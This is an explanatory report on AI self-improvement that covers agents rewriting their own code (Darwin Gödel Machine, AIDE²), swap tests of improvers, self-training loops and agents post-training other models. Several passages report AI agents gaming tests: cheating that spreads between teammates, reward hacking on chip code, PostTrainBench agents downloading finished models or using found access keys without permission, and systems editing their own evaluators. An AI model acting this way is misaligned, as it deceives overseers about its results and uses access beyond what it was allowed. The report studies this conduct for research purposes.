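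Warnings from honest teammates worked better at stopping cheating from spreading. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning that named the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted often cheated again on a new problem, but this largely stopped when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

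The most useful check on research results is probably to have a separate agent repeat the work. Maier reports that agents in the 936-agent experiment checked results reliably when they ran the code. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly fixed mistakes in their own work before they published it, often within hours. A second agent that reruns the same program will reproduce its bugs, as the economics audit shows. An agent that writes a new program from the description of the method is more likely to notice them, but this takes more work.

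Two agents can still make the same mistake. Torres summarises an account by a competitor in a protein-design contest, who found that a separate reviewing agent helped but did not guarantee correct work because the agents shared assumptions. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors independently will together miss 4%, but if they are copies of one model and tend to miss the same errors, they may together still miss close to 20%. Using models from different companies should help, though they may have learned some of the same errors from similar training data. A critical review also helps little if the agent being reviewed responds only by adding caveats, as the agents in the shadow evaluations often did.

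### More papers than reviewers

All these checks take time or computing, and papers are arriving faster than people can review them. FARS produced about one paper every two and a half hours. Analemma selected 88 volunteers to review the papers, and 55 submitted at least one review. After three weeks, 26 papers still had no reviews.

Conferences face the same problem on a larger scale. NeurIPS ran an AI-text detector on the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. The detector classified 28.2% of the submissions as AI-generated throughout. ICLR's main conference doesn't allow papers written purely by AI, but its senior workshop chair, Yanan Sui, told Scientific American that organisers usually lack reliable ways to detect them.

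In October 2026, arXiv, the server where many AI papers appear before formal review, began capping submissions. At its 2026 pace, FARS alone could write nearly 290 papers a month.

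## Letting a research agent rewrite its own code

A system like FARS could write hundreds of papers without getting better at writing them, because people wrote its harness and the harness stays the same. But a harness is a program, and agents are good at changing programs. A loop that keeps the best-scoring version of a training script can also keep the best-scoring version of a research agent. EURISKO was an early attempt at this, and its changes to its own control code always caused bugs. Today's agents can make working changes to their own code, but it is much harder to show that a changed agent is better at making the next change.

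### From proof to testing

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that could rewrite any part of itself. He called it a Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. The program has a utility function, which scores outcomes, and a set of axioms. It searches for a proof that a rewrite would give it higher expected utility than continuing unchanged, and makes the rewrite only if it finds one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a rewrite can replace the part of the program that searches for proofs.

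If the axioms are true, a Gödel machine never adopts a change that only looks good. But for real AI systems, it is almost never possible to prove that a change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool sounds helpful, but a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another, depending on the model's training. Nobody knows how to prove which will happen, but it can be tested by running both versions on the same tasks and comparing the scores. Later systems therefore replaced proof with testing, which gives a much weaker guarantee, since a better score may be due to luck or may not carry over to other tasks.

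STOP, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2024, is a very simple system of this kind. It starts with a short program, the improver, that uses a language model to find higher-scoring versions of any program it receives. The improver then receives its own code as input. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. So a loop like this can also make the improver worse, and the worse version then carries out the next round.

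The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites a whole coding agent. It starts with a simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, and that agent reads its own test records, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The archive keeps every version that can still edit code, including poor ones, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one. Two of the steps that led to the best agent lowered the score.

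After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a test that uses real software projects, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. It had learned to edit a few lines instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts and pick the best. These changes also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wasn't used in the run. It solved 19% of SWE-bench problems with the original agent's code and 59.5% with the improved code.

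In a separate run, the original agent made all the changes, and the gains soon tapered off. This suggests the improved agents were also better at rewriting code, which makes sense because rewriting an agent is a coding task. Research also involves choosing what to try and deciding which results to trust, so an agent that gets better at coding may not get much better at research.

### How AIDE² works

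AIDE², which the company Weco AI announced in September 2026, rewrites a research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE² as one loop inside another.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code, a score to raise and a fixed dollar budget for model use and experiments. It drafts new solutions, repairs the ones that crash and refines the promising ones. After each attempt it sees a public score. When the money runs out, it submits one solution. The tasks include training models, solving puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents.

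In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far. The rewritten agent attempts every task, and AIDE² grades it by its average private score:

g(a) = (1/T) × Σ rₜ(xₜ)

Here T is the number of tasks, xₜ is the solution agent *a* submits for task *t*, and rₜ is that solution's score on data the agent never sees. AIDE² runs each task several times and averages the results. If the grade beats the best so far, the outer loop edits the new version next.

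As with other hidden tests, an agent can't raise its private score by exploiting the public data. Across three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that were rejected had a higher public score than the version they were meant to replace, so a loop with only public scores would have adopted them.

Testing a rewrite costs far more than writing it, so Weco used a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, for the outer loop and a cheaper one, Gemini 3 Flash, for the inner loop. The outer agent was Weco's commercial research agent, which people had developed over two years. Weco kept it throughout the main run, so the improved agents did none of the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted version is the starting point for the next. The main run was not recursive under the stricter definition in the first section, which requires the improved system to carry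 out the next round.

### Eight days and 99 rewrites

In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. AIDE² accepted seven of them, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

Seven acceptances are less impressive than they sound. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, worked out what happens if no rewrite is any better than the original and the scores vary only by chance. A loop that keeps every new record will still accept

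1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

of 99 rewrites on average, and there is about an 11% chance that it will accept seven or more. Weco repeated the whole process twice, and those runs accepted two and four rewrites, no more than luck alone might produce. The size of the gain is better evidence. At 0.075, it is more than ten times as large as the differences of 0.004 to 0.007 that Srikanth and colleagues treat as noise.

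The original agent always refined its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all of its attempts could descend from a single draft. The final agent divides its attempts among five styles of solution, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite". Every five steps, it tries the best solution so far in a different style. It also reads a short summary of its recent attempts instead of the full history. On two benchmarks, this made its prompts about 50 times shorter by the end of a run, leaving more of the budget for new attempts. If at least 15% of its attempts crash, it adds the most common errors to its instructions.

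An experienced engineer could have thought of any of these changes. Some of the new code has no effect. For example, the agent has a rule to avoid picking a solution that scored well by luck, but the rule never changes which solution ranks first.

The final agent's code also includes a patch for a faulty scoring script, which had marked a solution as failing every test case if one case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² could have exploited the script but repaired it instead. However, the patch may have raised the agent's grade without making it better at research. It also shows that the loop could affect how the grading worked, and another such change might be harmful.

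### Three tests of self-improvement

There are three tests that a self-improving agent might pass, each harder than the one before:

- The agent got better at the tasks that the loop used to choose between versions.
- The gain holds on new tasks that played no part in that choice.
- The better agent is better at making the next improvement.

A system can pass the first two tests with an improver that never changes, and many useful systems do. Only the third test shows that the improver itself has improved. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a similar standard, which requires the changed improver to produce a better next improvement than a frozen copy of the old one would. Letting a system edit its improver is not enough, because the edits may have no effect or make the improver worse.

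AIDE² passes the first test, because the rise in its grade was much larger than the noise. For the second, Srikanth and colleagues used four benchmarks that had not influenced the run. Each has its own scale, and higher is better:

| Benchmark | Original agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest puzzles) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
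| MLE-Bench (data-science competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the original on all four, so AIDE² also passes the second test. Its advantage over the human-built agent is less clear. The two tied on FML-Bench, and their difference on MLE-Bench could be chance. The final agent was clearly better on ALE-Bench, but the human-built agent did no better than the original there, so it was a weak baseline. The forecasting result is striking because the run included no similar tasks, but it comes from a single task that each agent tried three times.

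The final agent's code also helped other models. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per attempt, it raised Gemini 3 Flash's score to 1,858, above the 1,796 that Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored with the original code. On MLE-Bench, it made no clear difference to Fable 5's results, so strong models may benefit less from the new code on some tasks.

Reward hacking also fell, although the loop had not selected for this. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up programs for graphics chips, then used those programs in real training runs. They counted a program as reward hacking if it crashed there or kept less than half of its measured speedup. The original agent's programs met this definition in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent's in 32% and the human-built agent's in 39%. The final and human-built agents differed by only three cases. The definition also counts good-faith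 optimisations that fail in practice. The fall therefore shows that the agent's results became more dependable, but it is weaker evidence that the agent became less inclined to cheat.

### Is the better agent a better improver?

Chen and colleagues explain why rising scores from round to round don't show that the improver is getting better. Let g(s, I) be the average gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. In an ordinary run, I₀ works on s₀, then I₁ works on s₁, and so on. The system and the improver change together, so nobody can tell which of them caused a larger gain.

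For example, suppose any improver raises system A's score by 0.1 and system B's by 0.8, perhaps because B has a serious bug that is easy to fix. If the old improver works on A and the new one on B, the new one looks eight times as good even though they are equally good. An improver may also get better while its gains shrink, because the system it is working on is already close to the best possible score.

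The solution is to give both improvers the same system and the same budget, then compare g(s, I₁) with g(s, I₀). Chen and colleagues call this a swap test. Srikanth and colleagues ran one, which they called an "ignition test", starting from the agent that AIDE² had accepted at step 47. That agent also did the rewriting in three runs of 50 steps each, and Weco's human-built agent did it in another three.

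The average final grades were 0.780 with the step-47 agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The step-47 agent reached roughly its final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the human-built one, which could mean that it improves agents faster. But the runs varied too much for three of each to show whether it does, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They considered more runs too expensive.

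Both averages also ended very close to the main run's 0.778. If scores on these tasks can't go much above 0.78, even a better improver couldn't have finished much higher. A harder set of tasks might give a clearer answer with the same number of runs. The result doesn't show that the step-47 agent is a worse improver either, and matching a product that took two years to develop is an achievement.

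AIDE² also selects agents by their research results, but the agent that does the best research may not be the best at improving agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, tries to address this by guiding its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants. This measure is closer to what the third test requires, but it takes longer to obtain. Akhbari argues that only a long series of generations can show how good a system is at producing its own successor.

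### What AIDE² could not change

Weco held several things fixed, partly to make the comparisons fair:

- the weights of both models, which only further training could change
- the set of tasks
- the grading rule, and the rule for accepting a rewrite
- the budget for each task

The fixed budget makes the gains more convincing, because no version could score higher by using a larger budget. The fixed models limit how much the process can improve the agent. A better harness can help Gemini 3 Flash search more efficiently, but it can't add much to the model's knowledge or skill. Each task also came with a score, so AIDE² could only get better at choosing questions by accident.

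Fixed tasks and grading rules also make the system safer and easier to study. If an agent could rewrite its own grading rule, its grade could rise without the agent getting any better, and nobody could compare grades from different rounds. Chen and colleagues found 14 systems that changed their own evaluators or tests, and eight reported no fixed outside standard for those changes.

### The cost of checking a rewrite

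Because these systems test changes to their own code instead of proving that the changes help, most of their work is testing. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks, even though it tested each new agent on ten tasks first and gave more tasks only to those that did well.

Checking gets more expensive as the improvements get smaller. Suppose an agent's grade varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01. If AIDE² grades two versions *n* times each, the standard error of the difference is

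SE = 0.01 × √(2/n)

Each version needs eight gradings for a real gain of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, and 32 for a gain of 0.005. Halving the gain quadruples the number of gradings needed, and gains usually shrink as the easy improvements run out.

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured these costs for agents that do ordinary software tasks. They define the tax as all the tokens an agent spends on improving itself, including attempts that it rejects. They compared six methods on two models. The simplest keeps a note of at most 2,048 tokens and revises it after every four tasks, using only the records of failures. It never tests whether the new note is better. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 89 tasks, the results were:

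| Method | What it changes | Tasks solved | Total tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Nothing | 69.7% | 186 |
| ReasoningBank | Stored strategies | 69.7% | 199 |
| Short note | One note | 78.7% | 215 |
| RRSI | The harness | 74.2% | 606 |
| Meta-Harness | The harness | 77.5% | 763 |
| EvoSkill | Skills | 71.9% | 899 |

In all four combinations of model and task set, the note did at least as well as the three token-heavy methods and used 65.6% to 71.0% fewer tokens on average. Checking accounted for 74.8% to 93.6% of those methods' token overhead.

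These results are a good reason to try something simple first, but they are weaker evidence against rewriting harnesses in general. Each method ran once in each setting, and the difference between the note and Meta-Harness in the table is a single task. The methods that used more compute also had to check their changes on only two or four recent tasks, so they had little to learn from. EvoSkill used more tokens to recheck its old versions than to do the 89 tasks, but its original design doesn't require this rechecking, which the researchers added to adapt it to a stream of changing tasks.

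The number of tasks matters even more. Meta-Harness used about 30 million fewer tokens than the note did to carry out the tasks, but it used 578 million on improvement. If it stopped improving and kept saving tokens at the same rate, the savings would match the tokens used on improvement after about 1,700 tasks. A company that runs the same research agent many thousands of times could easily save more than that.

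A company also has to consider what else it could do with the money. *Dalek* cites a study in which automatic rewriting of harnesses did not consistently beat the much simpler approach of using the same computing to let the original agent do more work on each task. Only 33 of the 90 systems that Chen and colleagues examined had a comparison with a stated equal budget.

### Systems that claim a better improver

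Of those 90 systems, 26 came with a claim that the improver itself had got better, and some comparison supported 23 of those claims. Only four of the comparisons were between an earlier and a later improver with the same starting system and budget. Three of the four favoured the later improver, and the fourth, for STOP, had a mixed result.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes one of the three. Its developers made two copies of an improved system, then had the original improver work on one and an updated improver work on the other. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. Over five rounds, the run that updated the improver gained 26.2 points and the run that didn't gained 20.7, with the gap growing every round. A steady advantage of about one point per round would also produce a growing gap, so this doesn't show that the improver's advantage was increasing.

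SpecRSI, which *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (2026) introduced in October, trains its improver on the results of earlier searches. In a swap test, the trained improver gained 6.9 points and the original 5.7, according to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026). In a 20-round experiment, the improver gained 42.1 points when SpecRSI retrained it every round and 21.2 without retraining. Unlike in the swap test, the two improvers soon had different systems to work on, but the result does show that the benefit of retraining lasted well beyond one round, even though the rule for retraining the improver never changed.

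*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that can rewrite both parts. The researchers first let hyperagents improve at judging papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then moved the meta agents to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Starting from the same basic task agent, the experienced meta agents raised the score by 0.620 in 50 rounds, while the original meta agent did not raise it in the typical run. Moving only the task agent gave a gain of 0.100.

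Chen and colleagues had excluded an earlier version of this experiment because it moved both parts together. The November 2026 version answers this objection by moving them separately. The experienced meta agents had added features to their code, such as a record of scores and notes on which changes had worked. These features would help with almost any subject, so they plausibly caused the gain.

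However, the basic task agent started at 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the 0.620 came from fixing the format, which let the model show an ability it already had. When a hyperagent started from a strong human-built grader, 200 rounds raised accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1% to 60.1%. The head start from earlier experience also mostly disappeared. After 200 rounds in which every hyperagent could keep rewriting its own meta agent, those with earlier experience scored 0.640 and those without it scored 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance.

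There is now fairly good evidence that a system can become a better improver, at least for a few rounds and with a clear score. There is much less evidence that the improvement speeds up. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reaches a similar conclusion. To show acceleration, researchers would have to repeat the swap test over many generations, find that the advantage keeps growing, and account for the resources used in checking. Weco's one swap test consisted of six runs of 50 steps each and did not show a clear difference between the two improvers.

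## Training a stronger successor model

AIDE² improved the code around two models and left the parameters of both alone. Making a stronger model means changing the parameters, either by training an existing model further or by training a new one from the beginning. There are three ways to hand that work to a model:

| Route | What the model does | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| It trains on data it made itself | Writes answers, and sometimes the questions and grades too | The starting model, the training program, and usually the questions or the verifier |
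| It runs another model's post-training | Finds data, writes or adapts training code, launches and checks the runs | The model to train, the measure of success, the budget, and often the recipe |
| It designs a whole new training run | Chooses the design, size, data and schedule | The goal, the budget and, in every public case so far, most of the choices |

### Learning from its own answers

The first route usually goes like this:

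1. The model writes several answers to each of a large set of problems.
2. A verifier throws out the answers that fail.
3. A training program adjusts the parameters to make the remaining answers more likely.
4. The improved model goes back to step 1, often with harder problems.

A model can learn from its own output because a verifier identifies which answers are right. If a model solves a problem one time in four, sixteen attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one right answer. Training on that answer makes the model more likely to solve the problem on its first attempt.

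In STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, a six-billion-parameter model explained its answers to multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The program kept the explanations that ended in the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, it was given the right answer as a hint and tried to write an explanation that led to it. After several rounds of training on these explanations, the model answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 60.0% for a copy trained on the answers alone. People supplied the questions, the answers and a few sample explanations. The filter was crude, because a guess among five options is right one time in five, and bad reasoning can pass the filter this way and enter the training data.

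In 2024, researchers at Meta led by Weizhe Yuan trained a model without an answer key. The model wrote several replies to each request, graded them itself, and was then trained to favour the ones it had graded highest. Over two rounds of this training, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, but its replies also more than doubled in length. Model judges often favour long replies, so some of the gain may be due to length rather than quality.

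R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, removed the human questions as well in 2025. It uses two copies of one model. The Challenger writes maths questions, the Solver answers each of them ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The Challenger earns a reward for questions that the Solver finds difficult:

r = 1 − 2 |p − ½|

Here p is the share of the Solver's answers that agree with the most common one. A question scores 1 if the Solver's answers split evenly and 0 if they are all the same. Three rounds raised a four-billion-parameter model's average score on maths tests by about 6.5 points. The paper describes this as starting from "zero data", although the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text.

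In SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT introduced the same year, a model reads a passage, writes notes on it, trains on them and then answers questions without seeing the passage. The model is rewarded for notes that lead to better answers, so it learns what kind of notes to write. It answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passages alone and 47.0% with the notes it had learned to write, slightly more than with notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But as it trained on new passages, it forgot the earlier ones.

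Companies now use versions of this loop routinely. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern post-training as many rounds in which a model writes new answers, another model or a judge scores them, and the training program uses the scores to update the model. It is well established that a model can learn from its own output, but it is still unclear how many rounds it can go through before this stops helping.

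### Why the gains level off

One cause is that the labels get worse as the questions get harder. In R-Zero, about 79% of the labels were right in the first round and only 63% by the third. Labels would get worse even if the verifier's accuracy stayed constant, just as worthless changes made up more of what the invented skill passed once useful ones became rare. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. If the model gets 80% of its answers right, 98% of the answers accepted for training are right. If the model gets only 10% right, that falls to 53%. A majority vote can do more damage, because the most common answer to a hard question may be a mistake the model makes regularly, and training on that answer makes the mistake more frequent.

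The answers also lose variety. Suppose a model starts by using methods A and B equally often, and A works 60% of the time while B works 50%. After each round, the model uses each method in proportion to its share of the successful answers. The odds in favour of A then grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, and after 20 rounds the model uses B only 2.5% of the time. It does better on the problems it practised on, but it will hardly ever try B, even if the next set of problems needs it. Yang Yue and colleagues found a similar effect of reinforcement learning in 2025. The trained models were more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but the original models often solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts at each.

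Feedback from outside the model removes the first cause. A proof checker is as accurate on a hard proof as on an easy one, and a program that runs code and measures the result isn't affected by the model's misconceptions. The survey by Wu and colleagues identifies feedback quality as a central constraint on self-improvement. Outside feedback helps less with variety, and it can't help with a problem the model never solves. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 64 attempts have about a 6% chance of producing even one success to learn from. The problems therefore have to be hard enough to teach the model something but easy enough for it to solve occasionally.

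*Frontis-MA1* (2026), from the company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, applies this to building models. Its training tasks are machine-learning problems, each with data, hidden answers and a program that scores submissions. The model practises four operations: drafting a solution, improving one, debugging one, and combining two. Each program it writes runs in a sandbox, and the training favours the kinds that scored well. A search harness then uses the same four operations on new tasks for hours at a time.

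Frontis tested the 35-billion-parameter model on MLE-Bench Lite, a smaller version of the Kaggle benchmark, with 12 hours per task on one consumer graphics card. With the same harness, the original model won medals in 39.4% of attempts and the trained one in 60.6%, so the gain came from the changed parameters. An enhanced search, which also used general tips from past experience, raised the trained model's rate to 71.2%, above GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness. A second, slightly smaller model improved from 34.8% to 53.0%. The gains also carried over to a different kind of benchmark, NatureBench Lite, where the trained model matched the best known result on 70% of tasks and the original on 50%.

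People still supplied most of the raw material. *Frontis-MA1* describes 5,758 training tasks, many of them based on Kaggle competitions that people wrote and collected data for. An automatic pipeline turned the competitions into tasks, and a model filtered out the poor ones. The human contribution matters because post-training has no existing stock of tasks comparable to the text available for pre-training, as Hall (2026) explains in *There is no posttraining data commons*. Pre-training could draw on Wikipedia, open-source code and decades of web pages, which people had written for other reasons. A model can help make tasks, but for most subjects somebody first has to work out how to score the answers.

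Training a successor on a model's output can also pass on the model's faults. Scribner mentions research in which unwanted traits passed from one model to another through training data. A verifier that checks only whether code runs would not filter out such traits, and each round would train the next model on them again.

### PostTrainBench

On the second route, an agent runs the post-training of a separate model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small base model, one test to improve its score on, internet access and 10 hours on a single H100 chip, but no starter code, data or recipe. Four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests make 28 combinations. The agent may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. If an AI judge catches it cheating, the agent receives the untrained model's score.

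In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model that solved none of the coding problems in a first check. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove examples that overlapped with the test, and started training on about 203,000 examples. Training timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed a missing file that stopped the trained model from loading, and the model then scored 28.7%. A final round of training on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The model fees came to $4.62.

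Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the first version of the paper. The table compares its models with the same base models given a few worked examples in the prompt, and with the official versions that the models' developers post-trained:

| Test | Base model with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School maths | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
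| Competition maths | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Science questions | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Coding | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Creative writing | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Health advice | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Weighted average | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Nearly all of the agent's lead over the prompted base model comes from the function-calling test, in which a model must produce a correctly formatted request to another program. The main thing to learn for that test is a strict format. On the other six tests, ten hours of post-training did about as well as putting a few examples in the prompt.

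Agents sometimes beat the official versions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one Google model to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent also won on the science questions, by 33% to 31%, but two points on a single test could easily be chance. Rank and colleagues caution that developers use thousands of chip-hours to make a model good at many things, while the agents had ten hours to make it good at one. The 51.1% is therefore only a rough guide to how agents compare with human teams.

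Scores on *PostTrainBench* have risen quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, averaged 9.9%, and Opus 4.5, released two months later, averaged 17.1%. A later version of the paper, for the ICML conference, reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent. Written procedures also help. *AutoTrainess* (2026) packages human experience of planning, data preparation, training and evaluation as skills, and agents with these skills consistently outperformed agents with only a command line.

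Some of the agents cheated. One downloaded a finished model instead of training its own, and others used access keys they found to generate data without permission. Clark quotes subtler cases in *ImportAI 449*. Kimi K2.5 read the health test's marking criteria and wrote training data to match them. Opus 4.6 trained on a public dataset that contained problems derived from the coding test, possibly without noticing. A judge can miss contamination like this, so even an honest agent's score may be too high.

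### What GPT-5.6 Sol did for Luna

The best-known example of the second route in a commercial product came in July 2026, when OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, had post-trained Luna, the smallest model in the same family. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a "fairly under-specified prompt". Sol had to find the right training settings, choose suitable chips, launch the training script and check that everything ran correctly.

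Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later explained that most of the configuration already existed because the company had used it to post-train Sol. Sol adapted that setup to a smaller model and ran the job. Liu estimated that without Sol, the work would have taken two researchers perhaps two more weeks. The saving is substantial, but it is mostly in what Epoch calls "Build" and "Run" work. People had developed the recipe, and Sol was training a model weaker than itself.

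Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card for GPT-5.6, which reports its safety tests, never mentions Sol's part in Luna's training. OpenAI has also not published a comparison with a version of Luna that people post-trained, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Sol did the job as well as people would have.

The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), also introduced an "RSI Index", which combines internal tests of AI research skills:

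| | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Writing fast code for chips | 61.1% | 49.2% | 22.4% | 29.3% |
| NanoGPT | 9.7% | 14.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 50.3% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 38.8% |
| RSI Index | 57.9% | 56.3% | 41.9% | 41.7% |

Sol's 16-point lead over GPT-5.5 on the index is large, and Sol did better on each of the four tests, but OpenAI doesn't explain in the post how it calculates the index. A plain average of Sol's four results is about 47%, well below its index of 57.9%. Luna beat GPT-5.5 on only one test, by less than a point, and lost clearly on two of the others, yet its index is slightly higher than GPT-5.5's. Either debugging counts for much more than the other tests or the index includes tests that the table leaves out. OpenAI gives no human score for comparison. It also doesn't say what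 "Lite" removes from PostTrainBench, so the 50.3% can't be compared with the 27.9% on the full version.

Terra did slightly better than Sol at post-training and clearly better on NanoGPT, though it costs half as much to use. A company might therefore benefit from using a cheaper model for some of this work and spending the savings on more attempts.

### A new algorithm or new settings?

A better training algorithm helps every model later trained with it, including the next agent, whereas better post-training helps only the model that receives it. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that if self-improvement is to compound, most of the compounding has to come from algorithms. Faster code eventually reaches the limits of the chip, and improvements from data are limited by the finite supply of human text and the tendency of generated text to repeat what the model already knows.

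To test whether agents can improve algorithms, Chi and colleagues collected ten research projects, each with working code for a different kind of training or model editing. An agent has four hours on one chip to change the code and can test its changes with a quick, approximate score. The final code then runs from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a separate program measures the result on the real test. Scores are set so that a model that has no information about the task gets 0, the project's original algorithm gets 0.1, and a perfect result gets 1.

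Six models at various effort settings made 290 attempts and averaged 0.166. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent made the project worse. The averages look poor partly because a perfect score is often impossible. On one task, it would require predicting every word of a text with certainty. Chi and colleagues didn't test people on the tasks, so a skilled researcher with four hours might also have scored 0.2.

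Of 263 submissions whose changes a model could classify, 141 changed only how the run was carried out, such as its length, its learning rate or which saved copy of the model to keep. Their average score was 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for example by altering the error that training tries to reduce, and averaged 0.226. Stronger models were also more likely to try such changes, so the changes may explain only part of the gap. When agents used more reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

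Some of the agents' most successful changes would be of little use to a later model. One project used reinforcement learning to teach a model a board puzzle, and the model trained with the original code solved 17% of the held-out puzzles. Several agents wrote a program that finds the best move, used it to label thousands of boards, and trained the model to copy the labels. Their models solved every held-out puzzle. This method works only where a short program can already compute the right answer, and no such program exists for the problems where people need a language model.

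That result also exposes a problem with the benchmark. It correctly counts replacing reinforcement learning with imitation as a change to how the model learns, but the argument for studying algorithms was that the gains would carry over to later training runs. Testing that would require applying the agents' best changes to projects the agents had never seen.

### Designing a whole training run

The third route would come closest to Good's machine that designs better machines. Developers planning a frontier model have to choose its size, design and mix of training data, and predict from small experiments how the full-sized model will turn out. They then have to commit the money, watch the run for weeks and decide what to do when something goes wrong.

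By December 2026, no laboratory had publicly shown a model making most of these choices for a new frontier model. Laboratories have shown AI doing parts of the work, as when AlphaEvolve slightly reduced Gemini's training time and the agents in the NanoGPT speedrun changed the optimizer. OpenAI's experimental models come closest. The AI systems that run those experiments also correct much of their own work, according to Scribner, but people still direct them. Claude Sonnet 5 improved a stronger model, an early Opus 4.8, but only by reducing that model's bad behaviour.

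OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. According to R&D World, METR's review found that Sol does not enable fully automated AI R&D.

Companies may have gone further in private, since the design of a frontier model is among their most valuable secrets. A convincing public case would need a record of who made each important choice, and a second model that people designed with the same computing budget. Nobody has published either for a frontier model. The second model would be extremely expensive, because a company would have to pay for a full training run mainly for comparison. It could instead compare models a tenth or a hundredth of the size, but then it would have to show that the result holds for larger ones.

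### From small models to large ones

Most of the evidence in this section comes from small models. The largest model that agents trained in PostTrainBench has about 4 billion parameters, and no model in AI4AI-Bench has many more than 7 billion. A change that helps at that size may not help a frontier model, and some changes that help frontier models don't help small ones.

An invented pair of training recipes shows how the order can flip. Let C be the computing used, as a multiple of a small experiment, and suppose the part of a model's error that training can remove shrinks as C grows:

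error of recipe A = 1.00 × C^(−0.10)

error of recipe B = 1.10 × C^(−0.12)

| Computing used | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.100 |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.834 |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.633 |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.364 |

In the small experiment, recipe B's error is 10% higher, so a loop that keeps whatever scores best would discard it. With 10,000 times the compute, B's error is about 8% lower. The two recipes have equal error at about 117 times the compute. A researcher who tested both at the first three sizes would see B catching up and might choose it for the large run. An agent could follow the same rule, but the choice relies on both trends continuing for another factor of 100 in compute, and the researcher can't confirm that without doing the large run.

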